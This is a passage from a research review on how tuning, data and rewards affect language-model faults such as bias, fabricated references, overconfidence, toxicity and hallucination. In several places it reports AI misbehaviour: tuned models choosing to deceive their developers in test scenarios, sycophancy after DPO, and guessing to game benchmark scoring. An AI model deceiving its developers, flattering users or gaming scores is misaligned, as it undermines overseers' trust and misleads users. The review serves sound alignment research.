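In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026) reused the 2,019 pairs of tweets and had Llama 3.1 8B, DeepSeek-V3 and a small GPT-4 model rate each tweet from 1 to 5 on 12 traits. They measured the effect with Cohen's d, the average difference between paired ratings divided by the standard deviation of the differences.

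The prejudice replicated in all three models. When they rated tweets one at a time, most effects were small to moderate. The effect for "articulation", one of the largest, was between 0.59 and 0.69, and the effect for "determination" was below 0.2. When the models rated both versions of a tweet together, most effects grew. For DeepSeek-V3 they rose by 52 per cent on average, and the number of traits with an effect above 0.5 went from 8 to 11. The models may have been judging formality in part, because the prompts asked about the tweet and not its author. In side-by-side ratings, other Llama models showed smaller effects than Llama 3.1 8B.

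One finding did not replicate. Hofmann and colleagues had found much more positive associations when the prompt named the group, but Kondapally and colleagues found that naming the dialect did not remove the prejudice. In side-by-side ratings, it increased the effect for DeepSeek-V3 and the GPT model. However, the first test replaced the tweet with the word "Black", while the second kept the tweet and added a label.

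Apsel and Jones (2026), in *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models*, repeated the word-association test on newer models, with and without reasoning. They used only the 15 of 21 stereotypes that had shown consistent bias before, so their averages are probably higher than they would be for the full set.

| Model | Bias without reasoning | Bias with reasoning |
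|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, and o3 for reasoning | 0.413 | 0.130 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.589 | 0.181 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.519 | 0.491 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.462 | 0.461 |

Without reasoning, the original result replicated in every model. Reasoning cut the score by more than two-thirds for Claude and the OpenAI models, but made no significant difference for Gemini or Llama. The reduction is easier to attribute to reasoning for Claude, because the OpenAI comparison is between two different models, GPT-4.1 and o3, which may differ in other ways.

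Apsel and Jones then tested neutral words that tend to appear near positive or negative words, such as "restore" and "cause". Reasoning did not weaken these associations in any model, so it does not seem to disrupt learned associations in general. It may prompt some models to apply what they learned about stereotypes in post-training. The researchers caution that the reasoning models could still be biased in ways the word lists do not detect.

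*ImplicitBBQ* (2026) compared models' bias when a group was named explicitly with their bias when it was only implied by characteristics associated with it. When the context left the answer open, all eight open-weight models showed more bias with the indirect cues, with a median gap of 0.25. Larger models were not necessarily less biased, as Llama 3.3 70B had the highest score for indirect cues, at 0.39, compared with 0.23 for the much smaller Mistral 7B.

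The gap did not replicate in the three closed models, which scored almost the same with both kinds of cue. This seems to conflict with the high word-association scores of GPT-4.1 and Claude without reasoning. The answer format may explain the discrepancy, since an open-ended question lets a model reply that it cannot tell, whereas the word-association test makes it pick a group for every word.

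## Testing whether preference tuning removes a fault or suppresses it

Some language models reject open stereotypes but still show hidden bias. A common explanation is that preference tuning only suppresses what a model learned in pretraining. That may be true of some faults but not others, so each fault needs its own test.

Tuning suppresses a fault if the tuned model seldom shows it in ordinary use but keeps the information or tendency behind it, and removes the fault if neither remains. A suppressed fault may return when a user phrases a request in an unusual way or a company trains the model further. Nobody can prove removal, because the next test might still find the fault, but each good test that doesn't find it makes removal more likely. Tuning can also leave a fault unchanged or add a new one.

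### Four tests and their weak points

| Test | Sign of suppression | Sign of removal | What else could explain the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compare the base and tuned versions on the same task | The fault is rarer after tuning | The same, so this test cannot tell them apart | The prompt suits one version better |
| Vary the wording and setting | The fault returns in some settings | It stays rare in all of them | Tuning made the model more sensitive to wording in general, or the tuning data covered the settings tested |
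| Probe the model's internal activity | A probe still finds the old information | A probe finds it in the base model only | The model needs the information to recognise the fault, or stores it in a form the probe misses |
| Train the model further on harmless data | The fault returns quickly | It stays at the tuned level | The new data teach the fault, or resemble the tuning data and keep refreshing the tuned behaviour |

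For the first test, the prompts for both versions should include the same few worked examples before the question, because a base model may otherwise continue the question instead of answering it.

The second test needs control questions unrelated to the fault. *Mapping from Meaning* (2025) gave paraphrased questions to the base and chat versions of Llama 2 and found that changes in wording consistently accounted for a larger share of the variation in the chat version's answers. If a tuned model's answers vary as much on the control questions as on questions about the fault, the variation is weak evidence that the fault remains.

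Probe results are easy to misread when the fault is a false belief. A tuned model has to represent the claim that people use only ten per cent of their brains in order to explain that it is wrong, so finding the claim inside the model is little evidence that the fault remains. A more informative probe would be trained to separate true from false statements on unrelated subjects, and then used to classify the myth. If a probe trained this way on the base model classified the myth as true, and one trained on the tuned model classified it as false, tuning would have changed more than the final wording.

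For the fourth test, a simple measure is

share regained = (rate after further training − tuned rate) ÷ (base rate − tuned rate).

If a base model endorses a myth 40 per cent of the time, preference tuning lowers the rate to 10 per cent, and further training raises it to 25 per cent, the further training has reversed half the reduction. The base model should go through the same further training, because its own rate may change too.

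### Fabricated references before and after tuning

Chen and colleagues tested nine open models, including base and tuned versions of Qwen3-30B, on computer-science references. The table shows the percentage of correct entries.

| Field | Base, 5 references | Tuned, 5 references | Base, 15 references | Tuned, 15 references |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authors | 19.2 | 15.5 | 10.3 | 9.1 |
| Title | 57.1 | 55.2 | 32.5 | 34.4 |
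| Year | 51.9 | 47.3 | 34.0 | 33.8 |
| Venue | 38.9 | 33.0 | 26.6 | 25.9 |
| DOI | 27.7 | 33.3 | 17.7 | 20.2 |
| Whole reference | 5.0 | 6.8 | 2.3 | 3.1 |

Tuning neither removed nor hid the fault. In every condition, more than 93 per cent of the references had at least one wrong detail. When asked for five references, the tuned model did worse on four of the five fields but got more DOIs right. It also gave slightly more fully correct references, so its correct details must have appeared together in the same reference more often.

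Even that small gain is uncertain. Each version had 2,000 references, five for each combination of 50 topics and eight citation styles, so 1.8 points amount to 36 references. Citation style made no difference to accuracy, so the eight lists on each topic probably repeated many of the same papers. A gain of 36 would be unlikely to arise by chance if all 2,000 references were independent, but repeated papers make chance a more plausible explanation.

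The result fits the explanation that the model never stored the missing details, since training it to prefer real references over invented ones cannot supply co-authors it never learned. However, the test required a fixed number of references in a fixed format, so the tuned model could not decline to give one. The test therefore measures what the model could recall. In ordinary use, where the model can decline, people might see fewer invented references. The tuned model had also been through other post-training, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of preference tuning.

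### GPT-4's calibration and later measurements

The best-known measurement of how tuning affects a model's probabilities comes from an older model, GPT-4. OpenAI tested it on multiple-choice questions before and after reinforcement learning, and Kalai and colleagues reprint the two charts. Before reinforcement learning, the probability GPT-4 gave to an answer was close to the share of answers given that probability that were right, but the two matched much less closely afterwards.

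This does not necessarily mean that GPT-4 lost information. Suppose a base model gives four options probabilities of .6, .2, .1 and .1, and is right on 60 per cent of such questions. If tuning in effect squares the probabilities and rescales them, they become .86, .10, .02 and .02. The model still picks the same option, so it is right just as often, but its confidence is now 26 points too high. Taking square roots and rescaling would recover the original values. If tuning had instead changed the order of the options, no such correction would work. An auditor with access to the probabilities can check whether one does by fitting a single temperature on half the questions and testing it on the rest.

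Newer measurements cover answers in ordinary sentences, where "Paris" and "It's Paris" should count as the same answer. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) sampled many answers to each question, had another model group them by meaning, and took the largest group's share as the tested model's confidence. Base models with 0.5 to 70 billion parameters were well calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence, but tuned models were not reliably so. A version of Mistral 7B trained with direct preference optimisation was much worse calibrated than the base model or a version with only supervised fine-tuning. The better calibration of the supervised version makes sense, because supervised fine-tuning uses the same loss as pretraining.

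Base models also lost their calibration when they reasoned step by step before answering. Nakkiran and colleagues argue that a model can learn to correct its overconfidence in pretraining only if it can predict, before it starts writing, how likely it is to reach its most common answer, and that this is hard when a long calculation comes first. Anyone who compares a base model that answers at once with a tuned model that reasons first may therefore blame tuning for an effect of reasoning.

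That may partly explain why the models in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) were badly calibrated in mathematics even before reinforcement learning on checkable tasks. The average gap between their confidence and their accuracy was already over 30 percentage points, and the training then made their overconfidence worse.

Reinforcement learning does not always have this effect. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) trained small Qwen models with several rewards. Rewarding only correct answers produced the most overconfidence, while rewards based on the Brier score generally produced good calibration. The Brier score penalises the squared gap between confidence and outcome, so overconfidence lowers the model's expected reward. For an answer with a 60 per cent chance of being right, the expected penalty is 0.24 at 60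 per cent confidence and 0.40 at 100 per cent.

### How direct preference optimisation reduced toxic output

For a preferred answer y₊ and a rejected answer y₋, the loss in direct preference optimisation (DPO) is

loss = −ln σ(β ln[P(y₊)/P₀(y₊)] − β ln[P(y₋)/P₀(y₋)]).

P is the probability that the model in training assigns to an answer, P₀ is the probability that a frozen copy of the original model assigns to it, and β is a constant. The logistic function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. At the start of training, P equals P₀, so the loss is 0.69. With β set to 1, doubling the probability of the preferred answer and halving that of the rejected one lowers the loss to 0.22. The loss depends only on the probabilities of the answers, so training can succeed while the parts of the network that produced the rejected answer stay in place.

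Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, found that this happened in GPT-2 medium, a small model from 2019. They trained a probe on about 560,000 online comments, and it recognised toxic text with 94 per cent accuracy. They then looked for neurons that pushed the model's activity in the direction the probe had learned. Each neuron adds a fixed vector to that activity, multiplied by how active the neuron is, and some of these vectors made insults and swear words more likely. Subtracting one of them lowered the model's toxicity score from 0.453 to 0.305, which is good evidence that it contributed to the toxic output.

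DPO lowered the score further, to 0.208, on 1,199 prompts chosen to provoke toxic text. Yet the parameters hardly changed, with a cosine similarity above 0.99 between the old and new values throughout the network. The toxic vectors were also practically unchanged, but their neurons had become less active because many tiny changes in earlier layers had shifted the model's activity away from the patterns that triggered them. Lee and colleagues conclude that DPO bypassed the ability to produce toxic text rather than removing it. They suspect the cause is the penalty that such tuning methods usually impose for moving away from the original model.

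The evidence that the components remain intact is strong, at least for this model. It is less clear whether they amount to a surviving fault, because a model also has to represent insults to translate a quarrel in a novel or moderate a forum.

Yang, Sondej and colleagues, including Lee, later corrected part of the explanation in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* (2024). They set selected neurons in four untuned models to their average activity after DPO. If DPO reduced toxicity by quieting toxic neurons, changing those neurons alone should have reproduced most of the reduction. The table gives the reduction in toxicity as a percentage of the reduction from DPO itself.

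| Model | 256 most toxic neurons changed | All neurons that lowered the toxic signal changed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 medium | 23.9 | 121 |
| Mistral 7B | 16.5 | 117 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.1 | 85 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 2.5 | 94 |

The toxic neurons explained little of the effect, especially in Llama and Gemma. DPO had made small changes to neuron activity throughout the network. Slightly over half the neurons lowered the toxic signal and the rest raised it. The last column leaves out the neurons that raised it, which probably explains the figures above 100. The intervention also somewhat reduced the text's word overlap with real Wikipedia text, so some of the drop in toxicity may reflect poorer writing.

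The vectors still barely changed in any of the four models, which supports the finding that pretrained components survive DPO. But the tuning does not work mainly by reducing the activation of a few of them. An auditor who inspected only the most toxic neurons in Llama would miss nearly all of DPO's effect.

### Do tuned models revert to pretraining?

Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, argue that models are elastic, meaning that they tend to return to the behaviour they learned in pretraining. They compare a model to two springs joined end to end, with the larger dataset as the stiffer spring. When further training disturbs the model,

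size of dataset 1 × change in fit to dataset 1 ≈ size of dataset 2 × change in fit to dataset 2.

If a model learned from 550 billion tokens in pretraining and 4 billion in tuning, its fit to the tuning data should therefore worsen about 140 times as much as its fit to the pretraining data. The proof assumes that the model learned all the data together, ignoring the order of training. It also assumes a particular distribution of frequencies in the data, and Ji and colleagues name this assumption as the proof's main limitation.

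In their first experiment, they saved three successive checkpoints while fine-tuning a base model. They then trained later checkpoints on the answers of earlier ones, and earlier checkpoints on the answers of later ones. Training later checkpoints on earlier answers gave a lower loss in all 27 comparisons, across three models and three datasets, though some differences were tiny (0.1719 against 0.1721 in one case). Elasticity would explain this, but so would a later checkpoint having already passed through the earlier state. The loss also depends on how predictable each checkpoint's answers are.

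In the second experiment, the researchers trained models on 1,000 to 10,000 positive film reviews, then on fewer negative ones. Models that had seen more positive reviews became negative faster at first, but the decline then levelled off. The initial drop was steeper in larger models and in those with more pretraining. A similar experiment on the safety of answers showed the same pattern.

This is weaker evidence of a return to pretraining than it seems, because the second round of training taught the opposite behaviour. A model that turns negative after training on negative reviews may simply be learning from them. The models with the most positive training also started from a higher score, so their scores had more room to drop. The main experiments used supervised fine-tuning, so they do not directly test preference tuning.

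Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, offer a different explanation for the same kind of reversal. In the simplest version of their theory, which treats all tokens as unrelated, the pull on a tuned behaviour is

pull = −p Σa² + (1 − p) Σb².

Here p is the probability that the model shows the tuned behaviour, the *a*s are the probabilities of each possible next token in answers that show it, and the *b*s are the same for answers that don't. A negative value weakens the behaviour. Suppose p is 0.9 and answers without the behaviour have ten equally likely first tokens. If answers with the behaviour have two equally likely first tokens, the value is −0.45 + 0.01, or −0.44. If they also have ten, it is only −0.08. Narrow, repetitive tuning data should therefore produce a behaviour that fades more easily.

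Their experiments agreed with this prediction. Models that had learned to give safe answers from more uniform examples lost the habit faster, even when the later training used general instructions unrelated to safety. Bad behaviour that the researchers had introduced by fine-tuning also faded after a few steps of harmless training. Reversal may therefore be common to all recently tuned behaviour, good or bad. The formula does not include the size of the pretraining corpus. However, the researchers could not measure the pull directly in a large model, and they too used only supervised fine-tuning.

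Huang and colleagues also found that training can still affect a model after the behaviour it taught has disappeared. They trained models to write positive text, trained them back until their scores were close to the original, and then repeated the positive training. The longer the first round had been, the faster the models learned in the third. So even if a fault returns in full after further training, the tuning that suppressed it may have had a lasting effect on the model.

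*Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to a large-scale test with harmless data. The researchers pretrained 6.9-billion-parameter models on corpora that differed only in their content about AI, then gave the models scenarios in which an AI system could act acceptably or misbehave, for example by deceiving its developers. A base model trained on ordinary web text chose the bad action 45 per cent of the time, compared with 9 per cent when added stories and articles about well-behaved AI made up about 1 per cent of the training text.

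All the models then went through the same supervised fine-tuning and DPO. With a prompt telling them to be helpful, harmless and honest, the rates were 34 and 9 per cent, so tuning had not erased the difference that pretraining made. This supports part of Ji and colleagues' case. But when Tice and colleagues trained the models on a further 728 million tokens of multiple-choice questions and Python code, the rates stayed close to their post-tuning levels.

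The two sets of results are compatible because the tests differed. Ji and colleagues tuned their models on at most 10,000 examples and then trained them on the opposite behaviour, whereas Tice and colleagues tuned theirs on over two million varied conversations and then trained them on unrelated material. The second test may also have been too weak, because the further training may have kept reinforcing the tuned behaviour. Its multiple-choice questions had already appeared in the tuning data, and its code came from the same collection as much of the rest of that data. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) argues that reversion comes mostly from examples that conflict strongly with what the tuned model would have written. If so, two equally harmless datasets could give different results, so a good test should use several.

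One result is hard to explain as either suppression or elasticity. Tice and colleagues pretrained another model with extra text about badly behaved AI. Before tuning, it chose the bad action 51 per cent of the time, more often than any other base model, but after tuning it did better than the model trained on ordinary text. They suggest that a model that represents bad behaviour more clearly may be easier to train out of it. A high fault rate in a base model therefore does not reliably predict a high rate after tuning.

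### Faults that tuning does reduce

Common misconceptions are the best counterexample to the claim that tuning changes only surface behaviour, since tuned models do much better than base models on TruthfulQA. Tuning can probably do this because the corpus contains both the myth that people use only ten per cent of their brains and many pages that correct it. Tuning can teach the model to favour the corrections whenever someone asks a factual question, and that habit can carry over to myths that were not in the tuning data. The model has no similar source of correct page numbers for an obscure paper. This would explain why tuning helps with misconceptions but did so little for Qwen's references.

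A tuned model that scores well on direct questions about a myth about the brain may only be suppressing it. A stricter test would ask the model, in more than one language, to proofread a paragraph that contains the myth, write a children's quiz about the brain, and answer a question that assumes the myth is true. If the base model repeats the myth in these tasks and the tuned model corrects or avoids it in all of them, removal becomes a better explanation than suppression.

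Later training can also change what a model knows. Berglund and colleagues taught GPT-3 invented facts by fine-tuning it, and OLMo 2 probably picked up its false cutoff date during later training. Such changes are not always improvements. Kalai and colleagues mention research in which fine-tuning on new information first lowered the hallucination rate and later raised it.

Tuning can also change a model's internal representations, though not always helpfully. Sun and colleagues' aligned models were less likely to represent race, yet their word associations were more biased. An auditor who saw only the first result might have concluded that tuning had removed a bias.

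### Distortions that tuning adds

Preference tuning also passes on the tastes of its raters. Psychologists have found in many experiments that people tend to like things more once they are familiar. A rater comparing two equally good answers may therefore prefer the more typical one, and tuning can turn a slight preference into a strong one.

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, β usually sets the strength of the penalty for moving away from the original model. The best possible tuned model then gives an answer *y* the probability

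P(y) ∝ P₀(y) × e^(r(y)/β),

where r(y) is the reward. Suppose the reward is the answer's quality, q(y), plus a small bonus for being typical, α ln P₀(y). The formula becomes

P(y) ∝ P₀(y)^(1 + α/β) × e^(q(y)/β).

When two answers are equally good, quality doesn't affect their relative probabilities. If the base model gives them probabilities of .6 and .4, and α and β are both 0.1, the tuned model gives them .69 and .31. If β is only 0.025, the probabilities become .88 and .12. The raters' leaning is the same in both cases, but the weaker penalty lets it have a larger effect.

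Raising probabilities to a power in this way has the same effect as lowering the temperature, so it can amplify social bias. It should also worsen frequency effects, because a common answer becomes more likely relative to a rare one even when raters cannot tell which is right. It would also produce the kind of overconfidence shown in the example with four options. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) cites research attributing overconfidence to a similar process, preference collapse, in which tuning leads a model to neglect alternatives that may be correct.

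Developers can check their own preference data for a leaning toward more probable answers. They would take pairs of answers that experts consider equally correct, calculate the probability the base model assigns to each, and test whether raters chose the more probable one more than half the time. The two answers should be about equally long, since longer texts have lower probabilities. More probable answers may also be clearer, so developers should have clarity rated separately before calling the preference a bias.

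Raters may also reward agreement, which could help explain why OLMo 3 7B became more sycophantic after DPO. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) notes that models trained on human feedback can adjust their confidence to match a user's beliefs. It also reports that instruction-tuned models are significantly more confident in an answer when it appears as their own than when the user supplies it. The paper attributes this partly to the conversational format, so raters may not be the cause. It is therefore better to ask a model to judge a doubtful reference in a new conversation, without saying where the reference came from or whether one believes it.

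## Reducing errors through data, rewards and retrieval

Developers can change the corpus, change what training rewards, or give the model documents to read when it answers. Each method reduces some errors but not others. For example, correcting the corpus's bibliographies will not stop a model from inventing references, and rewards cannot teach it the birthday of someone the corpus never mentions. Changing the network directly has helped little so far. Switching off neurons improved results on references by only about one percentage point.

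| Fault | Most direct remedy | What the remedy leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Common misconception | Add corrections to the corpus, or tune the model to prefer them | Specialised myths with few published corrections |
| Rare fact | Restate it in the corpus, or retrieve it | Facts that nobody thought to add or index |
| Event after the cutoff | Retrieve it | Questions for which the search fails |
| Fabricated reference | Retrieve the record, and reward declining | Real papers that do not support the claim |
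| Overconfident guess | Penalise wrong answers more than abstentions | Errors the model has no sign of |
| Biased choice between people | Rebalance the corpus if it exaggerates the imbalance | Bias that sampling or tuning adds |

### Removing and restating text

Deduplication removes repeated text. A typical program breaks each document into short overlapping runs of words and drops the document if it shares most of them with one already kept. This reduces a myth pasted onto a thousand pages to roughly one copy, but it does the same to legitimate repetition, such as a widely reprinted obituary. It also does little about misconceptions that people restate in their own words.

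Identical copies are a poor way to teach a fact. In the experiment with invented passages about Mars, models forgot facts faster after seeing exact copies than after seeing paraphrases. A developer can therefore have a model rewrite a passage about a rare fact in many ways and spread the versions through the corpus. The rewrites should state each fact in both orders to avoid the reversal curse. If a fact needs roughly 65 appearances in 15 trillion tokens, restating a million facts in passages of 100 tokens would take 6.5 billion tokens, or 0.04 per cent of the corpus. Choosing and checking the facts is harder, because a mistake in the original passage would also appear 65 times.

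Filtering removes whole documents that a classifier scores badly. It works better on stylistic problems than on factual errors, because a page that spreads a myth shares many words with a page that debunks it. Offensive language is easier to recognise, but removing all of it has drawbacks.

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, trained versions of the small model Olmo-1B on about 20 billion tokens of C4, which its makers had filtered to remove offensive text. For some versions, they added posts from 4chan, a forum known for abuse, making up as much as 25 per cent of the training text. They then tried several ways of making the models less toxic, including steering, which shifts a model's internal activity away from a direction associated with toxicity while it writes. An automatic tool scored the output on two sets of prompts from 0 to 100, with higher scores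 meaning more toxic text. The loss on ordinary web text measures how much each treatment damaged the model.

| Treatment | Toxigen prompts, no 4chan | Toxigen prompts, 10% 4chan | RealToxicityPrompts, no 4chan | RealToxicityPrompts, 10% 4chan | Loss, no 4chan | Loss, 10% 4chan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 | 31.2 | 46.1 | 2.60 | 2.62 |
| Instruction to be respectful | 32.1 | 29.1 | 31.0 | 24.8 | 2.62 | 2.62 |
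| Supervised fine-tuning | 39.3 | 37.6 | 28.0 | 25.8 | 2.68 | 2.71 |
| DPO | 38.9 | 27.5 | 29.7 | 13.0 | 2.71 | 2.73 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 | 24.8 | 20.1 | 2.63 | 2.65 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 | 13.3 | 7.1 | 2.88 | 3.23 |

The model trained with 4chan posts was more toxic before treatment but less toxic after every treatment. Li and colleagues attribute this to how networks store concepts. A network represents more concepts than it has dimensions, so some concepts have overlapping directions. In a toy network, a pattern overlapped less with others as it became more common in the training data. If the direction for toxicity overlaps little with others, a developer can suppress it without affecting much else. Probes on Olmo-1B detected toxic text slightly more accurately when the model was trained with 4chan posts, which supports this explanation.

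The strong-steering figures exaggerate the benefit, because strong steering damaged the model trained with 4chan posts much more than the clean model. Medium steering of the 4chan model gave a loss of 2.85, close to the clean model's 2.88 under strong steering. In that comparison, the 4chan model was far less toxic on Toxigen (8.2 against 19.8) but slightly more toxic on the other prompts (14.3 against 13.3). The DPO result is more convincing, since the two models' losses were almost equal.

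With steering, the benefit shrank once 4chan posts exceeded 10 per cent, and Li and colleagues advise developers to find the right amount by experiment. Their models were trained on only about a thousandth as much text as a current model. Still, the result agrees with Tice and colleagues' finding that extra pretraining text about badly behaved AI led to better behaviour after tuning. It is not known whether the same holds for false beliefs. A cautious developer would keep pages that quote a myth in order to refute it.

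### Teaching new facts after pretraining

Developers often discover a missing fact only after pretraining, and the obvious fix is to fine-tune the model on the right answer. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) found in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* that this can make the model less accurate on facts it had already learned. They asked Google's PaLM 2-S each question many times, with ten different sets of worked examples, and classed a fact as unknown if the model never gave the right answer. They then fine-tuned the model on different mixtures of known and unknown facts and tested it on other questions.

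The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones, and they did little harm until it had learned them. When it trained only on unknown facts, it still answered 95.6 per cent of the questions it had originally known best if training stopped at the best point. After 50 passes through the data, that figure was 55.8 per cent. Across all the mixtures, accuracy on the full test followed

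accuracy (%) ≈ 36.9 + 7.3k − 8.3u,

where *k* is the share of the training set made up of known facts the model has learned, and *u* is the same for unknown facts. With a half-and-half mixture, learning all the known facts and a tenth of the unknown ones gives 40.1 per cent. Learning everything gives 36.4.

Developers can avoid most of the damage by stopping training early or by removing the unknown facts. But they should not keep only the facts the model knows best, because training on facts it always recalled gave an accuracy of 40.5 per cent, compared with 43.6 per cent for facts it recalled only some of the time.

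In *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025) found that the overall share of new facts in fine-tuning data matters less than whether every fact of one type is new. They invented people with a birth year, a death year, a university and a degree subject, and taught a small Qwen model about some of them before fine-tuning. When all the fine-tuning examples about one attribute, such as degree subject, were about unfamiliar people, the model's accuracy on that attribute for familiar people fell by more than half. Even a few unfamiliar examples did serious harm if there were no familiar examples of the same type. Adding a few familiar facts late in training restored much of the lost accuracy.

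Such forgetting might happen because the model runs out of room, because it learns a general habit of guessing, or because new facts interfere with similar old ones. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues, 2026) tested these explanations by changing only the names in the new facts. Teaching a model that an invented city called Bergadena is in Greece led to mistakes about real cities such as Milan. Replacing the invented names with labels like "Loc_fcfb42" caused almost no forgetting, even with a million new facts. A lack of room or a habit of guessing should have caused errors in both cases, so interference is the best explanation.

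The team also compared ways to prevent the damage in a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model. Attention layers move information between tokens, while feed-forward layers seem to store most facts.

| Fine-tuning method | New facts learned | Old facts answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Change all parameters | 94.6% | 78.0% |
| Change only feed-forward layers | 94.1% | 78.2% |
| Change only attention layers | 1.0% | 93.1% |
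| Change all parameters, with self-distillation | within 1.5 points of the first row | about 91% |

Training only the attention layers suits a developer who wants to teach a format or style but no new facts. Self-distillation allows a developer to teach new facts as well as a format or style. The developer first trains the model briefly on familiar facts and saves a frozen copy, then trains it on the new facts while penalising it for moving away from the copy's probabilities.

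Both methods also worked in a more realistic test with 15,000 examples of general instructions, though there was less damage to prevent. Kaplan and colleagues report that ordinary fine-tuning lowered accuracy on old facts by 7.4 percentage points from its peak during training. Compared with accuracy before fine-tuning, the drop was 2.6 points, while self-distillation produced a gain of 3.1. Their experiments included no reasoning models and no model larger than 8 billion parameters, so the size of the problem in current systems is uncertain.

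### Scoring rules that reward guessing

Rewards can change what a model does when it lacks a fact. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 5 per cent chance of being right is then worth 0.05 points on average, so a model that always guesses will outscore an equally knowledgeable one that abstains when unsure. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine graded answers as simply right or wrong, with no credit for abstaining. Tuning a model to do well on such benchmarks encourages guessing.

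Their proposed remedy is to state a confidence target, *t*, in the question's instructions. A right answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points. For an answer with a probability *p* of being right,

expected score = p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t).

The score is positive only when *p* is greater than *t*, so a model should answer only when its confidence exceeds the target.

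| Target *t* | Cost of an error | Expected score at 60% confidence | Expected score at 80% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | +0.6 | +0.8 |
| 0.5 | 1 | +0.2 | +0.6 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.6 | +0.2 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −3.0 | −1.0 |

Kalai and colleagues mistakenly give the penalty for a wrong answer at t = 0.75 as 2. With that penalty, guessing would raise the expected score at any confidence above 67 per cent.

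Abstaining also withholds correct answers. Suppose a calibrated model is asked 1,000 questions and is 90 per cent confident on 500 of them, 60 per cent on 300 and 20 per cent on 200. If it answers them all, it gets 670 right and 330 wrong. With a confidence target of 0.75, it answers only the first 500 and gets 450 right and 50 wrong. It avoids 280 errors but loses 220 correct answers. Kalai and colleagues want the target stated openly because that exchange is worth making for drug doses but not for a pub quiz.

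If the rule is given only in the prompt, a model that is 90 per cent confident when it should be 60 per cent confident will still answer and lose points. During reinforcement learning, the same losses would train it to abstain on questions of that kind, because the reward depends on how often it is right.

### Rewarding accurate confidence

A model can also answer every question and state how confident it is, leaving the user to decide where to draw the line. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to do this with the reward

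reward = c − (q − c)²,

where *c* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and *q* is the stated confidence. The second term is the Brier score, which makes overconfidence costly.

The first term is necessary because a model trained on the Brier score alone could get a perfect score by giving an answer it knows is wrong and stating zero confidence in it. With both terms, an answer with probability p of being right earns p² on average if the model states its confidence honestly, so the model always does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right. A logarithmic penalty, the usual alternative to the Brier score, doesn't guarantee this, because an answer with an even chance of being right would earn −0.19 on average, less than the zero for a deliberate mistake.

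Most of the training questions came from HotpotQA, where each question requires facts from two paragraphs. The researchers removed one or both of those paragraphs from two-thirds of the examples, so that the model often lacked the evidence it needed. They measured calibration by sorting answers into ten groups by stated confidence and averaging the gap between confidence and accuracy across the groups.

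| Model | Accuracy, HotpotQA | Calibration gap, HotpotQA | Accuracy, six other tests | Calibration gap, six other tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Rewarded for right answers only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Rewarded for accuracy and calibration | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

The calibration reward lowered accuracy on HotpotQA by less than one percentage point. It improved calibration more than prompting did, since telling the ordinary model to analyse its uncertainty reduced the gap only from 0.37 to 0.34. Calibration was much worse on unfamiliar tests, where the gap of 0.21 is still too large for a user to trust a stated confidence of 90 per cent. In a related experiment on mathematics, the researchers first trained the model to imitate 500 written analyses of uncertainty. This improved calibration on other subjects but lowered accuracy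 on them from 50.9 to 43.8 per cent, possibly because the imitation stage made the model forget some of what it had learned.

A model can be well calibrated on average even if its confidence scores don't separate right answers from wrong ones. A model that is right 62 per cent of the time could state 62 per cent confidence for every answer and have no calibration gap. Damani and colleagues' model had an AUC of 0.69 on HotpotQA, so a randomly chosen right answer received a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one only 69 per cent of the time. If the two sets of scores follow bell curves of equal width, a cut-off that withholds half the wrong answers would also withhold about a quarter of the right ones. Over 1,000 questions, this would avoid about 190 errors and lose about 150 correct answers.

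Rewarding only correct answers can also make models worse at abstaining. Damani and colleagues cite AbstentionBench, a test of unanswerable questions, on which fine-tuning for reasoning often made models worse at declining to answer. Developers of commercial models face the same tradeoff between wrong answers and withheld ones. Anthropic's September 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that the model abstains less than Mythos 5 on factual questions without search. It gives more correct answers but also more incorrect ones, and its net score is slightly lower.

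### What retrieval repairs

Retrieval is the best remedy for rare facts, recent events and the details of references, because the model can copy them from a document instead of relying on what it learned in training. A company can also correct a document in an afternoon, without retraining the model or risking new errors in other facts it has learned.

Retrieval leaves several faults in place. A search can return the same myth that was in the training data. The model can also misread a page, cite a source that does not support the claim, or copy a reference incorrectly. Tools that check links catch only dead addresses. Retrieval also does not correct biases, such as a tendency to assign the management workshop to Ben.

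Failed searches need particular attention. Suppose a search finds the right page for 80 per cent of questions and the model then answers 95 per cent of those correctly. On the remaining 20 per cent it guesses, and is right 30 per cent of the time. Its error rate is

0.80 × 0.05 + 0.20 × 0.70 = 0.18.

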